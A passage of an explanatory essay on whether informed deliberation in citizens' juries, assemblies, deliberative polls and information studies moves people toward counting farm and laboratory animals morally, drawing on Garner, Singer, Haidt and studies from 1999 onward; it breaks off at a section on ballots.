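# Whether informed deliberation moves people toward including animals in their moral views

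## What counts as deliberation, and what counts as including animals

Moral consideration for animals means giving weight to their interests for their own sake, not only for their usefulness to people. A being whose interests count in this way has moral standing. Most people grant animals a little moral standing, since few would defend torturing a cat, but most of the same people buy food from farms that confine animals by the thousand. Philosophers, lawyers and campaigners who want to give animals more weight often hear that the public disagrees. A common reply is that people would agree if they knew the facts and had time to think. Since about 1999, researchers and governments have gathered evidence on this claim from citizens' juries on animal organs, ballots, persuasion experiments, university courses on the ethics of meat, and a 2026 Danish citizens' panel on pigs.

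Several groups rely on the claim that informed deliberation moves people toward including animals. Animal advocates do so when they call for citizens' assemblies on farming. The British political theorist Robert Garner has defended deliberative democracy from an animal rights perspective, partly because the case for animals rests so heavily on argument. Some writers on AI want systems to follow idealized preferences, meaning what people would want if they were better informed and had reflected, and the results of that approach depend heavily on whether those preferences cover animals. *Deliberation may improve decision-making*, an essay by Rethink Priorities, a research group close to the effective altruism movement, is less closely tied to the claim. It counts animals among those whom present institutions leave unrepresented and argues for deliberative reform, but it does not claim that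 deliberators would side with animals.

The claim is hard to test as it stands, because "include animals" and "informed and reflective" can each mean several things.

### Four levels of inclusion

A hen in a barren battery cage lives with other birds and has less floor space than a sheet of office paper. Someone who says she matters may mean any of the following.

- Level 1: animals count to some degree. The hen's pain is a reason not to hurt her. A person at this level objects to a worker who kicks the cage for fun, and may still buy the eggs.
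- Level 2: animals deserve stricter welfare rules than now. The hen should have more room, a perch and a nest box. The egg farm carries on.
- Level 3: harmful practices should end or shrink even at real cost to people. The cages go, and if eggs become dear or scarce, people pay more or eat fewer.
- Level 4: animals' like interests count equally, or animals have a right not to be used. The hen's interest in not suffering weighs as much as a similar interest of a human being, or nobody may keep her for eggs at all, even on a good free-range farm.

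Each level requires a premise that the level below it does not. To move from Level 1 to Level 2, a person has to believe that the present rules fall short. That is largely a question of fact, and a good briefing can settle much of it. Level 3 adds that better treatment is worth what people must give up for it. Someone may think that hens deserve better but that poor families' grocery bills matter more. Level 4 adds that species makes no difference to how much a like interest weighs, which no fact about hens can establish. So a survey in which nearly everybody agrees that hens can suffer is evidence for Level 1 at most.

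The inference can fail in the other direction too. A voter may back a ban on cages because of salmonella, or because she dislikes big egg companies, without any concern for the hens. Her vote supports a Level 3 policy but is no evidence that she holds even the Level 1 view. It is therefore important to distinguish a value shift, which is a change in what a person thinks matters morally, from a change in policy opinion that follows from new facts.

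### How a jury, an assembly and a deliberative poll work

A mini-public is a small group of ordinary citizens, chosen largely by lot, who learn about an issue, discuss it and give a judgement. Three formats account for most of the research.

Citizens' juries are the smallest, with about 10 to 30 members. *A citizens' jury on euthanasia/assisted dying* (Walker, Egan and colleagues, 2019) describes one held in New Zealand in March 2018 on whether the law should let doctors help a patient to die. A steering group of four people with differing views considered the wording of the question. The researchers wrote to about 150 people picked at random from the electoral rolls, offering $200 in supermarket vouchers and asking anyone with a strong fixed position to stay away. Ninety-three people declined, most for practical reasons such as work or family, and the researchers could not reach another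 forty. Seventeen were willing, and fifteen of them became the jury.

On a Wednesday afternoon the jurors filled in a questionnaire and heard two witnesses, one on the law and one on palliative care. They had Thursday to think. On Friday they heard five more witnesses: one for each side of the ethical argument, a speaker from the disabled community, a speaker on the Māori understanding of death, and a relative of someone who had died wanting the law to change. Each spoke for 20 to 30 minutes and then took questions. On Saturday morning the jurors deliberated with a facilitator while the researchers stayed out of the room. They reported at midday and then filled in the questionnaire again.

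A citizens' assembly has more members, up to a few hundred, and more time, and it usually has government backing. *When mini-publics and maxi-publics coincide* (Farrell, Suiter and colleagues, 2020) follows the Irish assembly of 2016–18 through its work on abortion, which the constitution then all but prohibited. A market research company recruited 99 members door to door to match the population in sex, age, social class and region. This is stratified sortition, a form of selection by lot. The recruiters turned away anyone who had campaigned on the assembly's topics or meant to. Members met over five weekends between November 2016 and April 2017. They received briefing papers days ahead, then heard and questioned experts, advocacy groups and people with personal experience, and talked at small tables with trained facilitators. At the end they voted by secret ballot. Their recommendations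 went to a parliamentary committee, and a referendum followed in 2018.

A deliberative poll surveys the same people before and after they study and discuss an issue. The American political scientist James Fishkin devised it to estimate what the whole public would think if it knew more and thought more. *Disaggregating Deliberation's Effects*, by Farrar, Fishkin and colleagues, reports a typical case from New Haven, Connecticut. Interviewers telephoned a random sample of 1,032 people in the region and invited them to a weekend in March 2002, and 133 came. Those who accepted received balanced briefing papers in advance. The organisers randomly assigned the participants to sixteen small groups with trained moderators, and the groups questioned panels of competing experts. Each participant who finished the last questionnaire received $200. Participants in deliberative polls fill out surveys and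 do not vote on a verdict because, as Democracy Journal's *Can We Deliberate Please* explains, nobody in power is waiting for one.

A poll collects private answers, which may fall anywhere on the four levels. An assembly or a jury has to agree on a joint answer, so a recommendation to enlarge the cages could be what every member believes or a compromise between people who want nothing changed and people who want the farm closed. Only the individual ballots or questionnaires can show which it is.

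### Who agreed to come

Suppose a jury on laying hens ends with far more support for a cage ban than an ordinary survey found. The members may have learned something (an information effect) or been moved by reasons they gave each other (a discussion effect). Or perhaps hardly anyone changed their mind, and the people willing to spend a weekend on the jury already cared about hens.

The general research gives good reason to take the last possibility seriously. The Irish researchers could not ask members about abortion until the third weekend, when 62 per cent favoured changing the constitutional position and 9 per cent wanted to keep it. In a national telephone survey from the same weeks, 23 per cent opposed reform. Two weekends of hearings might explain part of that gap. But members had been answering a more general question, whether the constitution should change, since the first weekend,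 and only 5 per cent disagreed, against 22 per cent of the public.

Support for repeal was 62 per cent in both the assembly and the national survey, but the assembly had fewer opponents and more undecided members. Farrell and colleagues suspect that conservative people declined to join a body that would discuss abortion under heavy press coverage. An invitation to discuss farm animals could put off farmers and keen meat-eaters in the same way, and matching the members to the census by age and region would not reveal their absence.

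*The Effects of Deliberative Polling in an EU-wide Experiment* (Sanders, 2012) compares people who attended a deliberative poll with a control group. In 2009 the organisers invited 600 EU citizens to discuss immigration and climate change for three days near Brussels, and 348 came. Between April and August, their average score on a 0-to-10 index of favourable attitudes to immigrants rose from 5.47 to 5.79, while the average among 729 people who did not attend went from 5.08 to 5.10. So the event had an effect, but those who attended already scored 0.39 points higher than the controls beforehand, which is more than the 0.32 points they gained.

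### Information, discussion and plain instability

The most common evidence that deliberation changes opinions is a count by Fishkin, reported in *The impact of deliberation on participants' opinions* by Involve, a British charity that promotes public participation. Across nine national deliberative polls, participants' average answers changed significantly between first contact and the end on 72 per cent of 58 indices of policy attitudes. The count doesn't show which way opinion moved or why, and a statistically significant shift may be no bigger than the one in Brussels.

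People's answers also change between surveys when they haven't deliberated. *Beyond Polarization* (Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues, 2026) studied two large online deliberative polls, one on the metaverse and one on generative AI, both with control groups who took the survey twice without deliberating. It measured how far participants kept their order relative to one another using Kendall's τ, a rank correlation that equals 1 if the order stays the same and is near 0 if the first order doesn't predict the second. In the 2022 metaverse poll, with 6,342 participants and 71 questions, the median τ was 0.248 for people who deliberated and 0.296 for people who did not. Deliberation produced more reshuffling on 69 of the 71 questions, but the effect was small compared with the instability in the control group. Few people had firm views on the metaverse in 2022, and opinions on meat may be steadier,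 but a before-and-after comparison of fifteen jurors with no control group cannot show how much of the movement is noise.

Two studies seem at first to disagree about whether information or discussion changes people's attitudes. In *When Does Deliberation Begin*, Goodin and Niemeyer tracked a four-day citizens' jury on the Bloomfield Track, a controversial road through rainforest in Far North Queensland, Australia. Participedia, an online catalogue of such exercises, has an entry on the jury. Jurors' attitudes changed more in the information phase than in the formal discussion that followed. Goodin and Niemeyer's explanation is that people do a lot of deliberating in their heads while listening. This is only one jury, though, and its members heard the witnesses together, so the information phase was not solitary reading.

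The New Haven poll included an experiment. Half of the small groups spent Saturday morning deliberating on the future of the local airport, and the other half on whether towns should share property-tax revenue from new businesses. Everyone answered the full questionnaire at midday, and then the groups swapped topics. When they answered it, both halves had received the same invitation and papers and had had the same weeks to talk at home, and they differed only in which topic they had just deliberated.

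Farrar and colleagues measured views on tax sharing with an index from −1 to 1, where higher scores favour sharing by agreement or with state incentives over each town keeping its own money. People who had discussed the tax moved 0.313 towards sharing. Those who had discussed the airport barely moved (−0.012) until they discussed the tax themselves, when they shifted by 0.318. (One sentence in the manuscript transposes the two groups, but the surrounding text makes clear which one moved, as does *Disaggregating the Effects of Deliberation on Policy Attitudes in the United States*, a summary by J-PAL, a research network that specialises in randomized trials.) On the airport, the group that discussed it moved 0.168 and the other group 0.085, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.392).

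Farrar and colleagues think familiarity explains the contrast. In the year before the poll, the main local newspaper had run 74 articles on the airport expansion and mentioned revenue sharing seven times, so people had already done their thinking about the airport. If that is right, questions about animals may differ in the same way. A weekend of deliberation could change a lot on the floor space of a hen cage, which few people have a view on, but it may change less on eating meat, where nearly everyone has a settled habit.

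The New Haven study's design separates the effect of the organised sessions from that of reading and chatting at home, but, as Farrar and colleagues acknowledge, it cannot separate information from discussion within a session. The Saturday sessions combined small-group talk with questions to expert panels, and people learned a great deal in them. Correct answers on tax sharing rose by 40.4 percentage points among those who had discussed it and by 6.3 points among those who had not. Involve therefore reads too much into the study when it contrasts it with Goodin and Niemeyer's as evidence that talk with other citizens causes much of the change. The two studies may both be right.

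Goyal and colleagues analyzed transcripts of a 2021 event in which 617 people at American colleges and universities discussed political reform, climate and the economy in 116 groups. A language model rated 6,232 statements for how far they supported the proposal under discussion, how well the speaker backed them up with examples, and how novel they were. When a group's statements were one point more supportive on a scale from 0 to 2, its members' support for the proposal rose by about 1.6 points out of 10, or about 1.2 among members who said nothing on the topic. The link was stronger when speakers justified what they said, and novelty made no detectable difference. Discussion seems to change opinions more through reasons than through new facts. But the study did not randomize what people said, and participants already persuaded by the briefing papers would have both spoken for the proposal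 and scored higher afterwards.

Sanders tested five explanations of the Brussels result: biased recruitment, gains in knowledge, the quality of discussion, pressure to conform, and the influence of experts, politicians and other participants. He found none satisfactory. Participants also came to think somewhat better of the European Union, which was not on the agenda. A friendly weekend among people from 27 countries may be enough to cause that change without any argument.

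### No fixed direction

Deliberation does not always push people the same way, so an advocate for animals needs to know more than which way it pushes. The fifteen members of the New Zealand jury on assisted dying all heard the same seven witnesses. Before the hearings, a majority favoured assisted dying, some were uncertain and one was opposed. Afterwards, nine were firmly in favour, five were firmly against and one was still uncertain. Four of the five opponents had started out uncertain or supportive.

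The jurors agreed that a new law would carry risks for vulnerable people. They disagreed about whether safeguards would hold and how much the risks mattered compared with the suffering of those who wanted the option. One opponent did not trust society to keep the restrictions in place, while a supporter who had weighed the safeguards called the negative points trivial. Walker and colleagues concluded that deliberation alone would not resolve the matter. They also note that they had told the jury that disagreement was acceptable, and that a jury instructed to find a compromise might have found one. The jury had only fifteen members, eleven of them women and thirteen over fifty, which is a weak basis for general conclusions.

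Larger studies have found similar results. In the 2022 event that Goyal and colleagues analysed, disagreement grew on 28 of the 71 questions among people who deliberated, and on two in the control group. In the 2023 event it grew on four of 44. Goyal and colleagues cite a review of eighty papers, of which roughly half found more polarization after deliberation and half found less. Involve describes a deliberative poll on joining the euro, held in Denmark in 2000, in which support rose from 45 to 56 per cent and opposition also rose, from 37 to 43, because almost no one was still undecided.

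Participants' views show some sign of a liberal drift. Those in Brussels became friendlier to immigrants. In Ireland, the undecided members moved towards a liberal abortion law, so an assembly that already leaned that way leaned slightly further. Voters in the referendum then backed repeal by 66% to 34%. Since they reached much the same view without sitting in the assembly, it is hard to say how much of the members' position came from the deliberation.

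The drift may also stop well short of the strongest option. The New Haven participants could choose between four arrangements: each town keeps its revenue, towns share by voluntary agreement, the state offers incentives to share, or the state compels them to. By the end of the weekend, they much preferred voluntary or state-encouraged sharing to keeping the money at home, but they had also become more opposed to compulsion. Levine, in *the "America in One Room" experiment*, relays a similar report by Fishkin and Larry Diamond that the most polarizing proposals of both left and right generally lost support among 523 American voters. If views on hens followed this pattern, deliberation would raise support for Level 2 and lower it for Level 4. Neither study is about animals, so this is a guess, but it is a reason not to assume that people who move up one level will keep moving up.

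Fishkin also holds that an opinion has more authority after it survives a serious hearing unchanged than it had before. So if an informed public heard the case for hens and still kept them in cages, that would be evidence against the claim that informed deliberation moves people toward including animals. The result could not be dismissed by saying that the public had yet to reflect.

### Singer's prediction and Haidt's

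The claim about animals rests on a theory of how reasoning affects moral views, which the Australian philosopher Peter Singer set out in *The Expanding Circle* (1981). Singer argued that human concern for others began with kin and members of one's own group. But once people have to justify their conduct to others, they need reasons that do not favour themselves merely because they are themselves, and such reasons apply beyond the family, the tribe and eventually the species. He compared reasoning to an escalator that may carry people further than they meant to go. The theory predicts that informed reasoning moves people up the levels, with no logical reason to stop before Level 4, equal consideration, which is Singer's own position.

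The psychologist Jonathan Haidt argued nearly the opposite in *The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail* (2001). He claimed that moral verdicts come from quick intuitions and that reasoning mostly comes afterward, to justify them. In interviews he and his colleagues conducted, people condemned harmless but disgusting acts and kept to their verdict even after they ran out of reasons. On this account, a meat-eater who reads a briefing paper on hens should come away with better arguments for eating eggs. Haidt thought private reflection seldom changes moral views but discussion can, because other people's words can trigger new intuitions and people care what their group thinks.

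The general research does not show whether Singer or Haidt is right. According to Farrar and colleagues, earlier deliberative polls found that the participants who ended up knowing the most also tended to change their views the most, which fits Singer better. The New Zealand jurors' explanations sound more like Haidt. One wrote that once the emotive reasons were out of the way "my life teaching took over". In *How Deliberation Happens*, Niemeyer takes an intermediate view, that people reason poorly alone but well enough in groups if the setting is right.

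A study of people's views on caged hens could test the two predictions against each other. It would count against Singer's if well-briefed groups, with farmers and contented meat-eaters properly represented, repeatedly supported bigger cages but not an end to cages. It would count against Haidt's if people who had only read the arguments, by themselves, came to want the cages gone at their own expense and still wanted this months later.

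## Citizens' juries on animal organs, farms and laboratories, 1999–2015

In the first mini-publics on animals, health ministries wanted to know whether the public would accept organs from animals, the European Union wanted a method for assessing farms, and British research bodies wanted to stop a fall in support for animal experiments. Nobody designed these exercises to test Singer's prediction or Haidt's, and the organisers seldom asked participants the same question at the beginning and at the end. In *Deliberative Democracy in Action* (2018), Garner examined whether the exercises had changed anyone's mind. He relied mainly on the organisers' reports for the organ panels, and for a group of committed opponents in Britain he conducted 21 interviews, some by email.

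### Organs from animals

Xenotransplantation means transplanting cells, tissues or organs from animals into people. In the late 1990s it looked like a possible solution to the shortage of human organs, but it required breeding animals for their parts, and infections might pass from the animals to patients and then spread. An EU-funded project later reviewed how twelve countries had dealt with xenotransplantation. Only the Netherlands, Switzerland and Canada had consulted panels of citizens, in each case at the request of the health ministry.

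The Dutch exercise came first, in 1999, as part of a wider public debate. Its participants recommended a moratorium. The government introduced one, but had decided to do so before it saw the results.

In 2000, a Swiss panel of 28 people, chosen to represent the population, met for eight days to consider xenotransplantation. Most wanted to allow it under regulation, and a sizeable minority wanted a moratorium. A large majority agreed that the conditions for breeding the "source animals" would not meet the animals' needs. Since majorities held both this view and the view that xenotransplantation should be allowed, some members must have supported it while believing that the animals would live badly, which is Level 1 without Level 3. The Swiss government had announced the same permissive policy a few days before the panel's final session, so it is hard to know how independent the recommendation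 was.

Canada held six forums on xenotransplantation in six regions, with 15 to 25 people in each, and they recommended a moratorium. Edna Einsiedel, who co-wrote an account of the consultation, told Garner that participants became less accepting of xenotransplantation as they learned more.

Academics ran the British version, Deliberative Mapping, in 2002 with funding from the Wellcome Trust, a medical research charity. The government had no role. Four panels of 8 to 10 citizens met for six 90-minute sessions and then spent a day with 17 specialists. They compared nine ways of closing the "kidney gap", the shortage of kidneys for transplant. Xenotransplantation came last. Many panel members had disliked it from the start, and opinion hardened against it after the day with the specialists. They preferred options such as encouraging organ donation and running health campaigns to reduce the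 need for transplants.

These results favour animals but are weak evidence of how much people cared about them. According to Garner, animal welfare played a part in most of the panels but was the main concern in none. People worried more about uncontrollable infection, and then about the ethics of crossing the species barrier and whether the operations would work. Like the voter who opposes cages because of salmonella, they could oppose animal organs for reasons unrelated to animal welfare. The British panels also had eight alternatives to choose from, so they could reject animal organs without accepting that patients would die for want of a kidney. A choice between only xenotransplantation and the waiting list would have been a much better test of Level 3.

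### Three juries on farm animals

The EU-funded Welfare Quality project set out to produce a standard method for scoring the welfare of animals on farms and in slaughterhouses. Miele, Veissier and colleagues (2011), in *Animal welfare*, describe how the project's scientists checked the method against what the public cared about. Among other consultations, they held citizens' juries of 10 to 12 members in Italy, Britain and Norway. They recruited for a range of views rather than a representative sample, with places for two vegetarians, two people on a tight budget, a halal or kosher eater, a parent of young children and four "mainstream" consumers, among others. The juries met weekly, for a total of about eight hours in Norway, ten in Britain and twelve in Italy.

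In the first session jurors wrote down what a good life for a farm animal would be, then heard three speakers on the ethics of using animals. A member of an organisation that promotes veganism argued for animal rights, someone from an animal welfare charity argued for better treatment, and a social scientist set out the view that animals are there to be used and that their welfare matters mainly because it affects productivity. The welfare position won the most support in all three countries. Jurors thought it legitimate to raise animals for food but wanted them to live better.

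A representative of a farming organisation then described modern farms, and many jurors found this by far the most interesting talk. They learned that broiler chickens often live only 35 days, in sheds of up to 20,000 birds, at up to 17 per square metre. None of the Italian jurors and few of the British had realised how intensive farming had become, and some were shocked. Most jurors were also surprised that free-range and organic farms have welfare problems too.

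The jurors' last sessions, on how to turn measurements into grades, give the strongest evidence of what they wanted. Welfare Quality gave farms scores from 0 to 100 on feeding, housing, health and behaviour. Most jurors wanted to reserve the grade "excellent" for farms that let animals outdoors, and many thought a farm should fail if it scored below 20 on any of the four measures. Most of the scientists the project consulted agreed with this minimum score, but the project's farm tests suggested that it would fail half of all farms in Europe. The final protocol therefore let a farm pass with one score between 10 and 20 until standards improved.

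It is safer to place the jurors quite high in Level 2 than in Level 3. Half of Europe's farms would fail their rule, which sounds like Level 3, but they also thought that thresholds should be realistically achievable. They might not have kept the rule if they had known how many farms would fail it, or if it had made meat more expensive.

It is less clear how far the jurors' views moved. They were already stressing space and natural behaviour in the opening exercise, before any expert had spoken. Asked again at the end what a farm animal needed for a good life, one British juror answered "to escape". Garner thinks the jurors disliked intensive farming from the start and disliked it more strongly as they learned more.

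### The dialogue on animal research, 2013

The share of British people who said they could accept animal experiments for medical research was 76 per cent from 2002 to 2010, then fell to 66 per cent in 2012 and 64 per cent in 2014, according to Times Higher Education's *Animal research* (2014). Research organisations responded to the first drop by drafting a Concordat on Openness, a set of commitments to tell the public more about what they do. Understanding Animal Research, the trade body for organisations that fund or conduct such experiments, commissioned a public dialogue to inform the draft. Ipsos MORI ran the dialogue and published the results as *Openness in Animal Research* (2013).

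Recruiters approached people on the street in London, Cardiff and Manchester and signed up 18 in each city. They set quotas for age, sex, class and ethnicity, and turned away anyone active in animal rights or animal research. Each group met for two full Saturdays, one or two weeks apart. Forty-eight people completed the whole process, according to the project's independent assessment, *Evaluation of a Public Dialogue on Openness in Animal Research* (Bennett, 2014).

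An oversight group chaired by UAR had the final say on what participants saw. Its other members were two research councils, a government department and the RSPCA, Britain's largest animal welfare charity. Three anti-vivisection and animal rights organisations refused any involvement in the project. The British Union for the Abolition of Vivisection (BUAV), which campaigned to end animal experiments, took part on conditions, including that participants would watch its undercover footage.

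Participants knew little at the start. Many thought that researchers mostly tested cosmetics, which was no longer legal in the EU, or used larger animals such as apes. On the first Saturday they received handouts on who does animal research and why, did a quiz on the facts, and heard a presentation on the range of views about its harms and benefits. An RSPCA specialist was there to give advice. Participants were surprised to learn that researchers used 1,453 monkeys and more than two million mice, and that some procedures are mild.

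As the day went on, participants in all three cities became more favourable to animal research, which Ipsos MORI attributed partly to familiarity. But most participants had assumed that the animals "retired" after an experiment. When they heard that laboratories kill most of the animals, many insisted that shortening an animal's life unnecessarily was a very serious harm, even if the killing was humane.

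Before the second Saturday, each person either read up on the subject or interviewed a friend or relative. They then watched short films giving the views of a medical charities' association, a research institute and BUAV, and films used to train staff to handle and inject animals. They also watched BUAV footage of researchers apparently breaking the law in British laboratories, and of procedures that seemed to cause more suffering than their official rating allowed.

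After watching the campaigners' film, many participants went back to opposing animal research, and some said they were "back to square one". One Londoner described losing their support during the film. The researchers' behaviour upset people as much as the injuries did, and several mentioned a lack of respect or compassion. Once the first shock had passed, many complained that they could not judge the film because they had never been shown ordinary practice, and some pointed out that campaigners had chosen the worst moments. They still remained less supportive than they had been before the film.

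If Ipsos MORI had stopped after the first Saturday, UAR could have reported that people accept animal research more as they learn more about it. A week or two later, BUAV could have reported nearly the opposite about the same people. At both points, these members of the public had received information and discussed it.

The dialogue cannot show whether the order of the material changed where people ended up, because all three groups saw the briefing first and the footage second. People who saw the footage first might have ended up just as hostile, or the later briefing might have reassured them. To find out, the organisers would have had to show the film to some groups on the first Saturday and to others on the second, and ask everybody privately for their views at the end of each day. Ipsos MORI reported opinions in words such as "many" and "most", and Bennett recommended more objective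 ways of recording them. In Bennett's questionnaire, 94 per cent of participants said that the dialogue had affected their views, but this figure does not show the direction of the change.

The dialogue does show that the choice of material mattered a great deal. The handouts and the film could both be accurate and still push people in opposite directions. This is a problem for anyone who appeals to what people would think if they were informed, because the answer depends on what goes into the briefing. One participant in Manchester wanted to see the cases where nothing had gone wrong as well as the small share, "only 5%", that the film seemed to show. A fair briefing would have to include both the bad cases and how common they are.

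The dialogue was also poorly suited to detecting changes in participants' basic moral views, because Ipsos MORI told them that the rights and wrongs of animal research were outside its scope. Facilitators tried to "park" the subject, but a minority kept returning to it. Participants did agree on a more modest principle, that people with an interest in the animals' welfare and no stake in the research should scrutinise what laboratories do. Pound and Blaug (2016) point out in *Transparency and Public Involvement in Animal Research* that the Concordat left this principle out.

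### The Boyd Group

The Boyd Group was a British forum made up almost entirely of people already committed to a side, whom mini-publics usually exclude. By the early 1990s Les Ward, who ran the anti-vivisection organisation Advocates for Animals, and Colin Blakemore, an Oxford physiologist who defended animal experiments, had tired of the hostility between their sides. They helped set up a regular meeting, named after its chairman, Kenneth Boyd, later a professor of medical ethics. Scientists, industry lobbyists, ethicists and animal protection groups attended. To let people speak freely, the group allowed members to repeat outside what they had heard but not who had said it.

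In 1998 the group's members jointly opposed testing cosmetics on animals, and they found much common ground on household products and on experiments with primates. They did not agree on genetic engineering. According to the group's 1999 paper, some members wanted to abandon it altogether and others wanted better regulation.

Nobody seems to have changed their mind on the central question. When Ward pressed the group to discuss whether animal experiments had any medical value, or to set targets for reducing them, members returned to their old positions. He left in 2006, partly because of the stalemate. The philosopher Stephen Clark, a regular participant, told Garner he was not sure anyone had ever moved from their "root convictions". Relations did improve, and Blakemore told a House of Lords committee that it is very difficult to go on hating someone after two or three hours across a table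 with a cup of tea.

### Garner's synthesis

Garner concluded that taking part changed people's opinions, usually in favour of more protection for animals. He cautioned that these changes came from the information participants received, that their values did not change, and that partisans were less likely to change their opinions.

He acknowledged that his evidence was weak. He worked mostly from other people's reports, which contained no test of the quality of the deliberation and incomplete measurements of changes in opinion. He said nobody knows for sure whether views in the organ panels changed over time. The 2013 dialogue also fits his general conclusion poorly, because opinion there moved first towards the researchers and then away from them. The finding that deliberation favours animals therefore rests mainly on the Welfare Quality juries, Einsiedel's recollection of Canada and the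 hardening of opinion in the British organ panels.

### Information without a jury

It is plausible that information caused the shifts in view, but these forums, like the New Haven poll, could not show this because they combined information and discussion in the same sessions. The British organ panels' views hardened after a day of meeting specialists, in which panellists both learned facts and discussed them.

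Giving information to people outside a jury is a better way to test what it can do by itself. Ryan, Fraser and Weary did this online in 2012 and published the results in *Public Attitudes to Housing Systems for Pregnant Pigs* (2015). Many farms keep a pregnant sow in a gestation stall, a cage in which she can barely move, for most of her four-month pregnancy. The main alternative is a group pen, which gives her room and company but exposes her to attacks from other sows. Participants first read a short list of arguments on each side and said which system they preferred. They could then look at two scientific reviews, a page of frequently asked questions, and images and videos from a Google or YouTube search. Afterwards they answered again.

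Support for stalls fell from 30.4 to 17.8 per cent (from 41 people to 24) among 135 Canadians and Americans recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. The researchers had expected it to rise, since experts see advantages and drawbacks in both stalls and group housing. Support for group housing rose from 56 to 71 per cent, and the number who supported it strongly rose from 55 to 84. Support for stalls fell much more among women (from 27.5 to 10 per cent) than among men (from 34 to 28.3 per cent). Of the 135 people, 88 gave the same answer both times, and a few moved toward stalls, including one who had strongly favoured group housing but changed sides after seeing the wounds that sows give each other.

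The study had no control group that answered twice without seeing anything in between. People's answers vary between surveys, as the online polls on the metaverse showed, but random variation would not by itself move so many people in one direction. A greater worry is that the second question stated that participants had now seen the information and asked whether their attitude had changed, which may have prompted some to say yes. Ryan and colleagues suspected the opposite, that people who had already given a view would be reluctant to abandon it. Participants could also read comments from earlier participants, so the study involved a little discussion too.

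As in the 2013 dialogue, pictures seem to have mattered most. Of the 135 participants, 121 looked at images or videos, and only about a third read either of the scientific papers. The searches returned campaigners' photographs of injured animals and the industry's photographs of clean stalls, and the researchers could not track who had seen which. They proposed a follow-up study that would randomly assign people to different kinds of information. In terms of the four levels, views moved towards Level 2. Both systems produce pork, and nobody asked participants to pay more for it.

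Visits to farms give a less selective view than a search engine, though the farmer still chooses what visitors see. Ventura, von Keyserlingk and colleagues, in *What Difference Does a Visit Make?* (2016), surveyed 50 citizens before and after they toured a dairy farm with about 500 cows. The visit eased some concerns, such as whether the cows had enough food and water and were handled gently. It reinforced or created others, especially about the lack of pasture and the early separation of calves from their mothers. So a visit can reassure people that a farm is competently run without making them accept practices that conflict with their idea of a decent life for a cow. The visitors volunteered because the subject interested them, so they are unlikely to be typical.

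Information alone, then, can change people's opinions on how farmers should keep animals. Discussion may still add something, but to test that, researchers would have to give two groups the same material and let only one of them discuss it.

### Facts and weights

The caveat about values matters most for the argument that an informed public would include animals in its moral views. Garner holds that almost everyone in these forums still thought at the end that people may use animals, and even make them suffer, if the benefit is large enough. New facts changed whether they thought the benefit justified the suffering. Jurors who learned how broiler chickens live decided that cheap meat was not worth that much suffering, but none of them concluded that eating chicken was wrong in itself.

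A small formula shows what he is claiming and where the evidence runs out. Suppose someone accepts a practice as long as

B > w × S

where B is the benefit to people, S is how much they think the animals suffer, and w is how heavily they count that suffering. Take a person for whom B is 10, S is 2 and w is 3. The right-hand side is 6, so she accepts the practice. If a briefing convinces her that the suffering is really 4, the right-hand side becomes 12 and she rejects it. She would reject it just the same if she had learned nothing about the suffering and had come to count it twice as heavily, with w at 6. The first change is an information effect on her policy opinion and the second is a value shift, but her verdict is the same in both cases.

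Garner reads the juries as cases where S, the suffering jurors believed animals experienced, rose while w, the weight they gave it, did not change. That is the natural reading when people say they are shocked by facts they had not known. But the juries mostly recorded verdicts, and a change in either S or w could change a verdict. To distinguish the two, the organisers would have had to give jurors the same imaginary case at the start and the end, with the suffering and the benefit specified, and see whether they judged it differently.

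Garner's definition of a value shift is also very demanding. He counts only people who come to believe that using animals is wrong whatever the suffering and whatever the benefit. He would not count a juror who began to give a pig's pain twice as much weight, or one who came to agree with Singer that like interests count equally, since that view does not rule out every use of animals. His finding is therefore that nobody he knew of adopted the rights version of Level 4. Participants could still have changed their views a good deal on how much animals matter, but the forums did not measure this.

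Some direct evidence supports his view. The Welfare Quality jurors heard a believer in animal rights argue for them, and most jurors preferred the welfare position. But their task for the remaining weeks was to judge a method for grading farms, which takes farming for granted. The 2013 dialogue had excluded the ethical question, and the Boyd Group kept mostly to topics where agreement was likely. These forums were therefore unlikely to produce many abolitionists.

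### Partisans and missing voices

The evidence that partisans did not change their views comes almost entirely from the Boyd Group, which differed from the juries in other ways. Most members represented organisations and may have felt bound to defend their positions. They were also experts. If people change their minds because they learn new facts, members who had worked on animal experiments for years had few to learn, which would be enough to explain why their views stayed the same. Garner similarly suggests that some ordinary jurors may never have had a view on broiler sheds or animal organs, and so may have been forming a first opinion rather than changing their minds. Farrar and colleagues explained the New Haven result in much the same way.

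Garner grants some truth in an objection that animal rights supporters could raise, that values stayed the same because hardly anyone in the room was there to challenge them. At most two of the twelve members of each Welfare Quality jury showed any sympathy for animal rights. He sees an element of tokenism in their role, and other jurors treated them with indifference or even hostility. The big anti-vivisection organisations stayed out of the Boyd Group altogether. But he argues that the organisers were not biased, because they tried to include every position and only a tiny part of the public supports animal rights. He adds that experts presented the rights view to the farm juries, and that the Boyd Group was open to abolitionists, who chose not to come.

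This is a good defence of the organisers, but it does not answer the objection. Giving a view seats in proportion to its public support makes sense if the aim is to mirror the public. But if the aim is to learn what people would think after a proper hearing of the arguments, the case for animal rights needs as much time and as good an advocate as the case against, however few people believe it at the start. None of these forums came close to that. Such a hearing may also be hard to arrange. Garner notes that forums which emphasise empathy and compromise put off the people who would make the case best. Someone who thinks laboratories violate animals' rights, for example, may not want to help improve them.

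In *Can Democracy Ever Favour Animal Advocacy?*, a piece for animal advocates, Garner suggests, despite his caveats, that deliberative democracy is more likely to produce the outcomes they want. He tells them that if they are sure of their case, they should have "nothing to fear" from a genuinely deliberative debate. The juries and the 2013 dialogue support this fairly well for advocates who want animals to have more space and outsiders to inspect laboratories, but less well for those who want people to stop using animals. The farm juries heard the case for stopping in one talk among several, in a session of two or three hours, and most jurors rejected it.

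## Ballots and surveys on farm animals, 2008–2026

The jurors who studied farm animals never had to say how much they would pay for better treatment. Voters in a referendum, by contrast, hear for months from opponents what a proposal will cost. Six votes held between 2008 and 2024 allow a comparison. Two were statewide votes in California, and the others were in Massachusetts, Switzerland, Denver and Sonoma County, California. Three of the six proposals passed, and all three limited how tightly farmers may confine animals.

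### Cages and crates

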